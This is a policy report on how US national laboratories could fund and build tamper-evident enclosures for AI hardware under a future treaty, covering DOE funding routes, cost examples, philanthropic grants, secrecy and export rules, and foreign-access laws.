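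Laboratory-directed research and development is the easiest way for a laboratory to start work that no agency has asked for. In March 2026, the Department of Energy told Congress in a report that it reviewed and agreed to every such project before work began. Five months later, it issued a new order, *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), under which the department's local field office approves the laboratory's overall plan but doesn't have to agree to each project. The order also says that individual researchers or small teams should propose a significant number of the projects.

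Internal research projects have to be at the forefront of a field relevant to the department's missions. An enclosure that reveals tampering would probably qualify, since the NNSA also needs such enclosures for nuclear inspections. But a project should normally be small and last no more than 36 months, and in most cases it can't depend on other money to reach its technical goals. Internal research can therefore produce a prototype, but somebody else has to pay for the next stage.

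### Work for outside sponsors

The department calls work for outside sponsors Strategic Partnership Projects. On 5 August 2026 it approved separate orders for federal and non-federal sponsors. Each order binds a laboratory once the department writes it into the laboratory's contract. Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, has had the non-federal order in its contract since 18 August.

Under the Department of Energy's *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), a federal contracting officer has to certify four things before a laboratory accepts work from another agency:

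- The work is consistent with the missions of the department and the laboratory, or complements them.
- It won't harm the department's own programmes there.
- It won't put the laboratory in direct competition with American companies.
- It won't leave the department with a harmful burden in future.

The agency must also confirm in writing that it has the legal authority to place the order and that, as far as it knows, the laboratory won't be competing directly with private firms. Approval can be quicker for later projects, because the contracting officer may approve a "master scope of work" and the laboratory can then decide for itself whether a new project falls within it. An agency that expected to order several studies of AI enclosures, seals and network taps would benefit from negotiating one scope for all of them.

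The Department of Energy's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) sets similar conditions for charities and companies. It also generally requires the sponsor to cover the government and the laboratory's contractor against liability claims. This could matter for an enclosure that disables the hardware inside it, because a design fault might destroy accelerators worth millions of dollars. The contractor may negotiate the requirement if the work is non-commercial and the results go into the public domain, so a charity that paid for an openly published design would have a good argument for leniency.

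In both cases the sponsor has to pay the full cost, so a laboratory can't offer a discount to a sponsor whose cause it supports. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *Terms governing Strategic Partnership Projects*, a contractor may do outside work only if the sponsor reimburses the full cost and the department's appropriations don't directly fund the work. The DOE Office of Science, which oversees Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge, applies the same policy to every outside project.

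### Cooperative agreements

A company can instead sign a cooperative research and development agreement and work alongside the laboratory. The Department of Energy's order *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026) requires the company to contribute something, such as money, staff, equipment or intellectual property. The order does not include the ban on competing with private firms that applies to work for outside sponsors.

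This suits AI enclosures well because a server maker knows where the heat goes and which parts fail. However, the parties can keep the results secret for up to 30 years to preserve their commercial value, while a rival state must be able to examine a treaty device's design. The agreement would have to exempt the design from secrecy at the outset, and the company may be reluctant to accept that if it hopes to sell the product.

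### A $2 million project, route by route

Suppose that a team at Sandia wants $2 million over three years to build an enclosure around one AI server and test whether specialists can get in undetected. The 5.48% internal research charge is a published figure. So is the administrative charge that the law allows the department to add for outside parties, which is at most 3% of the full cost. Staff rates are not in the department's report, so the rest of the example is assumption:

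- Equipment costs $300,000, of which $240,000 is for eight accelerators at $30,000 each.
- A researcher costs $250,000 a year in salary and benefits.
- For each researcher, the laboratory adds $80,000 a year for general administration and $120,000 for other overhead, such as buildings and technical support.

A researcher therefore costs $450,000 a year before the other two charges. If the department pays for the project directly, the sum works out as follows:

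1. Dividing $2 million by 1.0548 leaves about $1,896,000. The other $104,000 goes to internal research.
2. Equipment takes $300,000, leaving $1,596,000 for staff.
3. At $450,000 each, that pays for about 3.5 staff-years.

An internal project doesn't contribute to the internal research fund, and the August order exempts it from general administration charges. Without these two charges, a researcher costs $370,000 a year, so the same budget pays for 4.6 staff-years. The example assumes that under the cooperative agreement, the company supplies the accelerators and pays the remaining $1.76 million in cash.

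| Route | Who has to agree | Overhead and charges | Staff-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct programme funds | A programme office in the department | $813,000 | 3.5 |
| Internal research | The laboratory, under a plan its field office has approved | $551,000 | 4.6 |
| Another federal agency | The agency and a contracting officer | $813,000 | 3.5 |
| Charity or company as sponsor | The sponsor and a contracting officer | $844,000 | 3.4 |
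| Cooperative agreement | The company and a contracting officer | $833,000 | 3.5 |

The table omits the 3% charge from the route for another agency because the federal order does not mention it. The law's wording looks broad enough to include agencies, and if so, that route would cost the same as a charity's. In the last three routes, a master scope of work could replace the contracting officer's approval of each project.

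The funding route makes little difference to how much work the money buys, except that internal research has an advantage. The assumed staff cost matters more. If a researcher cost $600,000 a year instead of $450,000, direct funding would buy only 2.7 staff-years. On either figure, $2 million pays for about one full-time person over three years, or a small team for one year. That might be enough to enclose a server and attack it a few times, but it would not produce a device ready for use in a treaty.

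The team would have to make a different case for each source of funding. A programme office would need a reason connected to its mission, another agency would need a reason to use a laboratory instead of a private firm, and a company would need a product. For internal research, the team would only have to persuade the laboratory. But the project would cost $667,000 a year, about a third more than Sandia's average for internal projects and more than three times Pacific Northwest's. A cheaper proposal, perhaps one that used a borrowed old server, would have a better chance.

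### Public money for verification

These sums are tiny by the NNSA's standards. The Department of Energy requested $30.0 billion for the agency in fiscal year 2026, an increase of 25%, according to the department's *Budget in Brief* (2025). That total includes money from reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget laws. The enclosure project would cost less than 0.01% of it.

The department's summary of the NNSA's spending on AI has no separate line for arms-control verification. At $667,000 a year, the enclosure project would take about 1.3% of the $52.4 million requested for AI in nonproliferation programmes in 2027. The NNSA could therefore fund it without a new appropriation if a programme manager was willing to give up something else.

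The expiry of New START in February 2026 makes such a manager harder to find. While the treaty was in force, anyone seeking money for inspection equipment could point to upcoming inspections. Now anyone seeking money for nuclear or AI verification research can only argue that a future agreement might need it. That argument is sound, since the equipment takes years to develop, but funders can easily put off acting on it.

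The laboratories' practice of charging staff time to sponsors adds to the problem. When a treaty project ends, a specialist in seals or enclosures has to find another sponsor and may well end up on unrelated work. If a government asked for help with an AI agreement five years later, the reports would still be in the archive, but many of the people who knew why a design had failed would have moved on.

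If the department included a separate budget line for AI verification in its request for fiscal year 2028, the money would arrive in October 2027 at the earliest. To start sooner, the NNSA would have to use money it already has.

### Philanthropic money

Private donors have moved faster than the government. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million in total for research on checking how AI hardware is used. Longview, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, accepted proposals until 6 June 2025. Applicants first sent a description of up to 300 words, which Longview aimed to answer within a month. It aimed to decide on full applications within three months.

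Longview made enclosures one of its priorities. It wanted them to fit existing high-end Nvidia accelerators with little loss of performance, and it asked applicants to consider whether to enclose a chip, a board, a tray or a rack. It also wanted to pay people to attack the results. Longview thinks that such hardware probably can't stop a state willing to break the rules openly, and that most private companies can be checked without it. It thinks the hardware is most useful for deterring a government or company that would cheat only if it expected to get away with it. The weapons laboratories designed their seals and enclosures against the same kind of opponent.

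The call was open to any type of organisation in any country, but a laboratory would have trouble answering a similar one today. Under the August order, a laboratory may respond to a charity's public call only if it won't compete head-to-head with other applicants and the call is for general research, not a specific hardware solution. A call for enclosures that fit Nvidia accelerators might not meet the second condition. The charity could avoid the problem by approaching the laboratory directly, as any other sponsor would.

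Overhead is a more serious obstacle. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) lists the terms of a group of donors that fund work to reduce nuclear dangers, including Carnegie, PAX sapiens, Longview and Founders Pledge. Carnegie and PAX sapiens allow 15% for indirect costs, which are expenses not tied to a single project. Longview allows 10%, with some exceptions. Founders Pledge has no fixed limit but prefers a low rate. Longview's AI call did not state a limit, so Longview may have been more flexible there.

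In the example, a $2 million project for a charity has about $1,156,000 in direct costs, made up of the equipment and the researchers' pay. The other $844,000 is indirect, or 73% of the direct costs. If a donor applied its limit to the direct costs, the gap would be large:

| Indirect costs allowed | Donor pays towards them | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $116,000 | $728,000 |
| 15% | $173,000 | $671,000 |

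The laboratory can't absorb the shortfall, because the sponsor must pay the full cost. It also can't use internal research money, which may not supplement a task that another customer is paying for. Donors' limits on administrative costs make sense for universities and think tanks, where donors want their money to go to research, but they in effect rule out funding a weapons laboratory.

The nuclear grants are also small, from $50,000 to $750,000 over two years. The call invited think tanks, university centres, independent non-profits and individual researchers, but did not mention government laboratories. If the donor paid the full rate and the project needed no equipment, the largest grant would pay for about 1.5 staff-years at Sandia after the charges, which is enough for a paper study of how to attack an enclosure.

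A donor could instead pay a university team to attack an enclosure while the laboratory builds it with internal research money. The August order allows internal money in cooperative agreements, so the two sides could work together as long as they kept their tasks separate. Each would pay its own overhead, and the donor's limit would apply only to the university. This looks like the most practical way to bring philanthropic money and laboratory engineers together.

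### Too slow and too expensive?

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year public programme costing about $30 million. It would develop a guarantee processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure until a prototype works in realistic conditions, and industry would then take over. They don't expect companies to do this unprompted, because none has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives, and private firms tend to underinvest in public safety. They also warn that spreading the money over unconnected academic grants would probably produce slow, piecemeal results with little relevance to the newest chips.

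They do not discuss the weapons laboratories, but their emphasis on speed and openness is a reason not to give one of them the whole job. The AVNG took more than a decade, far longer than an accelerator stays competitive. Governments caused part of that delay and would have delayed a start-up too, but Sandia's change to larger silicon wafers was also due to take about nine years. A new organisation would probably also spend less on overhead. If it paid $300,000 per staff-year, compared with Sandia's assumed $450,000, the $2 million project would provide 5.7 staff-years instead of 3.4.

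The best argument for using the laboratories is the expertise and equipment they already have. The Department of Energy justifies outside work partly on the grounds that it can offer specialised facilities and expertise when private ones are inadequate. It cites earlier contributions such as instruments for lunar landing missions and security equipment for the Olympics, and says interesting outside projects help it recruit and keep staff. For AI enclosures, the relevant assets are people who have tried to defeat seals as a hostile state would, and equipment for scanning walls and taking chips apart.

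A new organisation would have to buy or rent that equipment. In the $2 million example, it could spend up to about $670,000 more on equipment than Sandia and still afford as many staff-years. It could hire experienced people from the laboratories, but they couldn't bring secret test results with them.

### Who should sponsor the work

A new NNSA programme line would provide the most continuity. The agency's nonproliferation programmes are already tasked with verifying international agreements on weapons of mass destruction, and the agency pays its own laboratories without having to show that no company could do the work. Engineers could stay on the subject for a decade. But the line would have to keep its funding in every annual budget, inside an agency that works mainly on warheads. It would also have to publish far more than the NNSA usually does, because Chinese engineers won't accept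 an enclosure whose design they can't study.

Ammann and Dalrymple's first option is a programme modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, in which several teams would compete by trying different designs at the same time. This makes sense for enclosures, since nobody knows whether a mesh, a radio sensor or a colour-changing material will work best around a hot server. The laboratories would be awkward participants because they are not allowed to compete directly for another agency's contract, even as a member of a company's team. But the agency could hire a laboratory separately to attack every team's prototype, and one with no design of its own in the contest would be a more credible judge.

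Their second option is a focused research organisation, usually a non-profit that hires a single team to solve one technical problem by a deadline. They expect it to be faster and better coordinated than competing teams. Longview considered giving such an organisation $2 million to $10 million to begin work on guarantee processors and enclosures, and hoped for working devices within two or three years. That hope seems optimistic if Ammann and Dalrymple are right that a prototype would cost about $30 million.

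Such an organisation could publish everything and hire anyone it liked. However, under a treaty, somebody would have to repair, update and retest the equipment long after the original deadline. Public funding can also end abruptly, as it did for Natcast, the non-profit that ran the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Private donations would give some protection against this, and the organisation could agree at the start to hand its designs to a laboratory when it closes.

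Several agencies could also sponsor the work together. The acquisition rule allows this for a research centre if one agency takes the lead, and the orders on outside work let any agency buy a study from a laboratory. The State Department would know what a treaty might contain, the Commerce Department already tests AI models and controls chip exports, and the Pentagon has its own hardware specialists. But each might regard AI verification as another's responsibility. A joint programme would need a lead agency with its own money, so joint sponsorship would not settle which agency should have the budget line.

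The government's least attractive choice is to set up a new research centre for AI verification. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's rewritten *Research and Development Contracting* (2025) limits the creation of new centres, and a new one would have to recruit many of the same specialists.

The best arrangement is probably for a focused research organisation to build the enclosures and a laboratory to try to break into them. The organisation could work quickly and openly, and the laboratory would do the work for which it is hardest to replace. If the organisation spent $3 million of a $30 million budget on attacks by Sandia, it would get about six staff-years at the assumed rates, enough for two people for the full three years. Commercial firms also test hardware for weaknesses, so to justify hiring the laboratory, the contracting officer would have to accept that an attack by people who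 think like a hostile state is a different service.

A laboratory could begin with an internal project of about $500,000, before anyone raised the $30 million. The project would pay for a borrowed server, a first enclosure and a report on how the team defeated the enclosure. The laboratory would have to submit the report to the department's research archive, where other builders could learn from it if the secrecy rules allowed its release.

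## Secrecy, foreign access and conflicts of interest

Sandia could probably publish the design of an enclosure for AI servers with little difficulty. Releasing a report on how its own specialists broke into the enclosure would be harder, although builders in other countries would learn more from the report.

### What the laboratories can share

The strictest secrecy rules come from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the Act, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, or about making plutonium and enriched uranium, is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists. Other national security information becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

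Radiation readings from a warhead can reveal Restricted Data, so warhead inspectors need information barriers. Engineers can seal a server rack without such barriers, so AI verification should be easier to separate from the laboratories' secret work than warhead verification was.

Export rules control a lot of unclassified information, including many detailed drawings, source code and manufacturing instructions, but published information is mostly exempt. Showing controlled data to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, has been on the Commerce Department's list of restricted organisations since 1997, so American engineers would need a licence to send it controlled technology.

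| Knowledge | Usual status | Needed for AI hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| How a seal, enclosure or barrier works | Public | Yes |
| Detailed drawings, source code, production methods | Often controlled, or a company's trade secret | Yes |
| Ways to defeat a device that inspectors use | Restricted or classified | Yes |
| Warhead designs and radiation readings | Restricted Data | No |

A host has to know how a seal works before allowing it into the building, so the design can hardly be secret. A method for opening the seal undetected is more sensitive, because it may work on every seal of that type. It also reveals what the attacker's tools can do, and a government may want to use those tools on someone else's containers.

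Under a treaty, this secrecy would give each side an advantage over the other. Suppose a seal has ten flaws, and an American and a Chinese team each have a 60% chance of finding any one of them. On average, both teams find 3.6 of the flaws, each team finds another 2.4 that the other misses, and 1.6 escape both. If neither team shares its results, each government has two or three ways to open seals that the other trusts. If both share everything, the designers can fix an average of 8.4 flaws, but neither side can tell whether the other has withheld one.

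### The end of the US–China exchange

A scandal about other secrets hurt the arms-control exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories, despite the exchange's security guidelines. In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox released a public version of its report on Chinese espionage. The committee alleged that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads, and it regarded scientific visits as one way China collected information.

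Los Alamos had already fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist whom investigators suspected of spying for China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. In September 2000, after about nine months in jail, he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information. American intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained warhead information by spying, but could not determine how much the information had helped China's own designs. Although Lee's case concerned computer files he had copied at Los Alamos and not the exchange, the suspicion of spying ended the exchange.

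Congress restricted visits to the laboratories by citizens of "sensitive" countries in a law of 5 October 1999, according to legislative notes on GovInfo. The older text of *50 USC 2652* describes a moratorium that the energy secretary could waive for a particular person or delegation.

Some contact continued. The US National Academy of Sciences kept up unofficial talks with Chinese arms-control scientists, and the two groups published a bilingual glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008. The governments also cooperated on protecting civilian nuclear material, which led to a training centre opening in Beijing in 2016. These contacts preserved some personal relationships and a common vocabulary but did not replace the weapons laboratories' work on monitoring methods.

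### Who may enter a laboratory

Since 15 April 2025, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have had to keep citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of areas closed to the public. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) traces the ban to proposals in both houses of Congress. ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024) reports that the Biden administration objected to an earlier version, arguing that the laboratories already screened their visitors.

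The ban is now in the U.S. Code's *10 U.S.C. § 6222*, which also covers nuclear weapons plants and sites that support naval reactors. American citizens and permanent residents are exempt. The energy secretary can waive the ban for an individual, but has to certify four things to Congress at least 30 days before the visit:

- Admitting the person is in the national security interest.
- The visitor will learn nothing classified.
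- The department has consulted other agencies on how to reduce the risks.
- The background check has found no previously unreported link to the military or intelligence services of one of the four countries.

The fourth condition applies only to unreported links, so a Chinese weapons engineer who discloses his employer could qualify, at least as the condition is worded.

The law also makes exceptions for IAEA inspections and for exchanges on nonproliferation or counterterrorism under a treaty or another binding agreement. Neither helps with AI at present, because the IAEA's inspections in the United States concern nuclear material and no AI treaty exists. States would want to test equipment together before signing a treaty, but the exchange exception would become available only after they signed, if it covered AI at all.

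Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge are not weapons laboratories, so the ban doesn't apply to them. MeriTalk noted in early 2025 that no similar provision kept Chinese or Russian citizens out of the department's other laboratories. Chinese citizens made about 1,900 short visits to the national laboratories in fiscal year 2025, held about 1,300 long-term research assignments and filled about 2,100 jobs. EIN Presswire's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* reproduces the letter in which Republican senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton cite these Energy Department figures.

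Lee and Cotton want to stop this access. They argue that Chinese law obliges all citizens, wherever they live, to cooperate with the intelligence services. Their worry is reasonable when a laboratory hires a Chinese physicist to study batteries. It matters less in a joint verification project, where the Chinese engineers are supposed to report to Beijing.

Their bill, the GATE Act, would extend the ban to all the national laboratories. The House version, the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026), adds Cuba to the list of countries and applies to a laboratory's "premises, information, or technology". A Chinese engineer in Beijing might therefore need a waiver to receive an unpublished drawing by email. The energy secretary could grant one after consulting the department's intelligence director and a senior FBI counterintelligence official. Unlike the current law,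 the bill has no exception for IAEA inspections or treaty exchanges.

In June 2026, Senator Mike Lee's office blamed Democrats on the energy committee for blocking the Senate bill (*Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, 2026). The House version followed on 13 August, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) lists no further action on it (*Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026*, 2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. The Energy Department opposed a similar proposal in 2024, telling AIP that it would have a "significant impact" on the laboratories.

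### The 2026 talks on site visits

While Congress was considering a wider ban, American and Chinese officials were discussing visits to the Energy Department's national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. The Chinese side raised the idea first, according to an October 2026 CNN report on Scripps News, and the United States was also open to discussing nuclear test sites. Most of the working-level nuclear talks took place on the sidelines of meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

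The US-China talks about visits to nuclear sites were informal and preliminary. Trump and Xi did not discuss the visits when they met in September, and China still refused any talks that might limit its nuclear build-up. A visit would not amount to an arms-control treaty or require either country to disclose its whole arsenal, according to Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites as fears grow*.

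Paul Dean, a former senior State Department arms control official, told CNN that reciprocal visits would be an extremely valuable way to build confidence. Other former officials suspected that China had raised the idea to create a good mood before a summit. Both views may be right, since an offer made for show could still lead to a visit if the United States accepted it and began asking about dates.

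Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a joint statement, *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (White House, 2026). They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). By early December, neither government was known to have agreed to a site visit.

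The access law would complicate a Chinese visit to the laboratories. Without a binding agreement, each Chinese visitor to a closed area of Los Alamos would need a waiver, and Congress would have to be given 30 days' notice. Pacific Northwest would be an easier place to start, and it has much of the relevant experience with seals and enclosures. A visit there would not have to involve AI, but the two governments would have to agree on who may enter, what they may carry and what the host may cover up. They would need similar rules for inspecting a data centre.

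### An interested supplier

Even if every visitor got a waiver, Chinese officials might reasonably refuse equipment from these laboratories. The laboratories design weapons aimed partly at China, and their verification work is also part of the rivalry. In the autumn of 2026, the NNSA tried out ways of detecting secret nuclear tests by setting off 16 tons of explosives underground in Nevada. The explosion imitated a test that the United States accuses China of carrying out in 2020. "You cannot evade American innovation," the agency's administrator, Brandon Williams, said in a news release.

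The laboratories also develop AI for national advantage. CSIS describes Sandia's work on AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command systems, and the use of OpenAI's models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for national security research. A 2025 law gave the Energy Department $150 million for the laboratories to build AI models with industry. A limit on AI training could restrict this work.

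The laboratories are also customers of the chip industry. Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* reports that Sandia has relied on companies such as Nvidia and AMD for its nuclear simulations for more than a decade and is working with Nvidia on new memory technology. Steve Monk, who manages Sandia's high-performance computing team, called the outlook for chip supplies "a bit stressful". Sandia might hesitate to publish a serious flaw in the chips of a company whose cooperation it needs. It is testing chips from a smaller firm, NextSilicon, so that it can do without the big suppliers if necessary, which gives it some protection.

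The laboratories might themselves be inspected. Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer has more than 40,000 accelerators and runs classified weapons simulations. If an AI agreement exempted such machines, other states would suspect the United States of training forbidden models on them. If it covered them, the laboratories would be designing devices to monitor their own computers, and would have a motive to favour designs that reveal less.

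Together, these interests are a strong reason to buy shared equipment from somebody else. A builder can favour its own side in many ways, some of which leave no trace in the hardware. For example, it could choose a sampling rate that misses the kind of work its government wants to hide.

The reply to concerns about conflicts of interest is that arms-control equipment has always come from interested parties. Russia's weapons institute built the AVNG, and Sandia supplied equipment for Votkinsk. In both cases, neither side had reason to assume the other's good intentions, so trust depended on what each could examine.

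A neutral builder can also be compromised. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a cipher-machine company in neutral Switzerland, and rigged machines it sold to governments around the world. Those governments might have examined American machines more carefully.

How much the builder's motives matter depends on how much an examination can find. Let *m* be the probability that the builder has altered a device, and *d* the probability that an examination finds an alteration. If an honest device always passes, the probability that a device that has passed is altered is

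*P* = *m*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *md*)

Suppose a Chinese inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a weapons laboratory has altered a device and a 5% chance that a neutral builder has.

| Builder | Examination finds 99% of alterations | Examination finds 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratory | 1% | 33% |
| Neutral builder | 0.05% | 2.6% |

A simple device from the weapons laboratory is a safer choice than a complicated one from the neutral builder. The reply is therefore convincing for seals, optical splitters and simple network taps. It is much weaker for a guarantee processor made with modern chip technology, because a teardown might miss a change and the builder's motives would matter a lot. It also does not answer the objection about sampling rates. The inspecting side would need its own engineers present when the specification was written.

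### Keeping the expertise and reducing the conflict

The smallest change would be to do the work on an unclassified campus, outside the fence around a laboratory's secret buildings. The access law could allow this, because it exempts buildings, or parts of them, that have no direct connection to the NNSA's mission and get no direct funding for it. Ambrose reports that the department may divide facilities that serve both weapons work and basic research.

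If the NNSA pays for AI verification from its nonproliferation budget, the building arguably supports the agency's mission, and the ban applies. If the Commerce Department pays, Chinese engineers may be able to enter. NNSA funding might therefore keep out the people the work most needs to convince. Even on a separate campus, staff may know secret ways to defeat seals and would have to avoid revealing them in conversation.

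Open designs avoid the problem of access almost entirely, because anyone can read a published drawing without entering a laboratory, and other countries can build their own copies. But a laboratory has to review the documents for secrets before releasing them, and a company may object if they describe its accelerators. Inspectors would still have to take samples apart to check that finished devices match the drawings. The unpublished flaws also remain secret unless both governments agree to exchange information about them.

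Universities have more freedom to work with foreigners and publish the results. A partnership like the one between MIT and Pacific Northwest on warhead inspection could work for AI. The university would work with Chinese colleagues, and the laboratory would try to defeat the published device. However, the defence act that introduced the laboratory ban also restricts the Pentagon's funding of research that American universities do with institutions it considers risky, most of them in China and Russia. A university may also not know enough about how a state would cheat, and the laboratory may not be allowed to tell it.

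The IAEA already has an independent body test its seals, and inspectors of many nationalities use them. Chinese and American officials both know how the agency works. But its mandate concerns nuclear energy, its member states would have to agree to extend that mandate, and it has no particular expertise in computer chips. It also gets much of its equipment from national laboratories, so giving it the work would add a neutral examiner but still leave suppliers with a stake in the outcome.

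States could instead create a technical body and lend it specialists from their own laboratories. A good precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which began work at the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1976 on how to monitor nuclear tests. Scientists from both Cold War blocs designed a worldwide seismic network and ran large trials of it before negotiations on the test-ban treaty began in 1994. A similar group for AI could write specifications and run tests without waiting for an agreement. But its task would be harder, because a network tap has to sit inside the host's data centre, whereas a seismometer can work far from a test site.

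Staff on loan from national governments would also have divided loyalties. UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, relied heavily on such experts. In early 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the commission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The body that replaced it employed its inspectors directly. A body inspecting AI hardware could do the same, but staff who had left their governments would gradually fall behind on the latest ways to defeat a seal. If it kept some specialists on loan for that reason, it could require people from at least two rival states to handle every device together. Their governments could still order them not to mention a flaw they already knew about.
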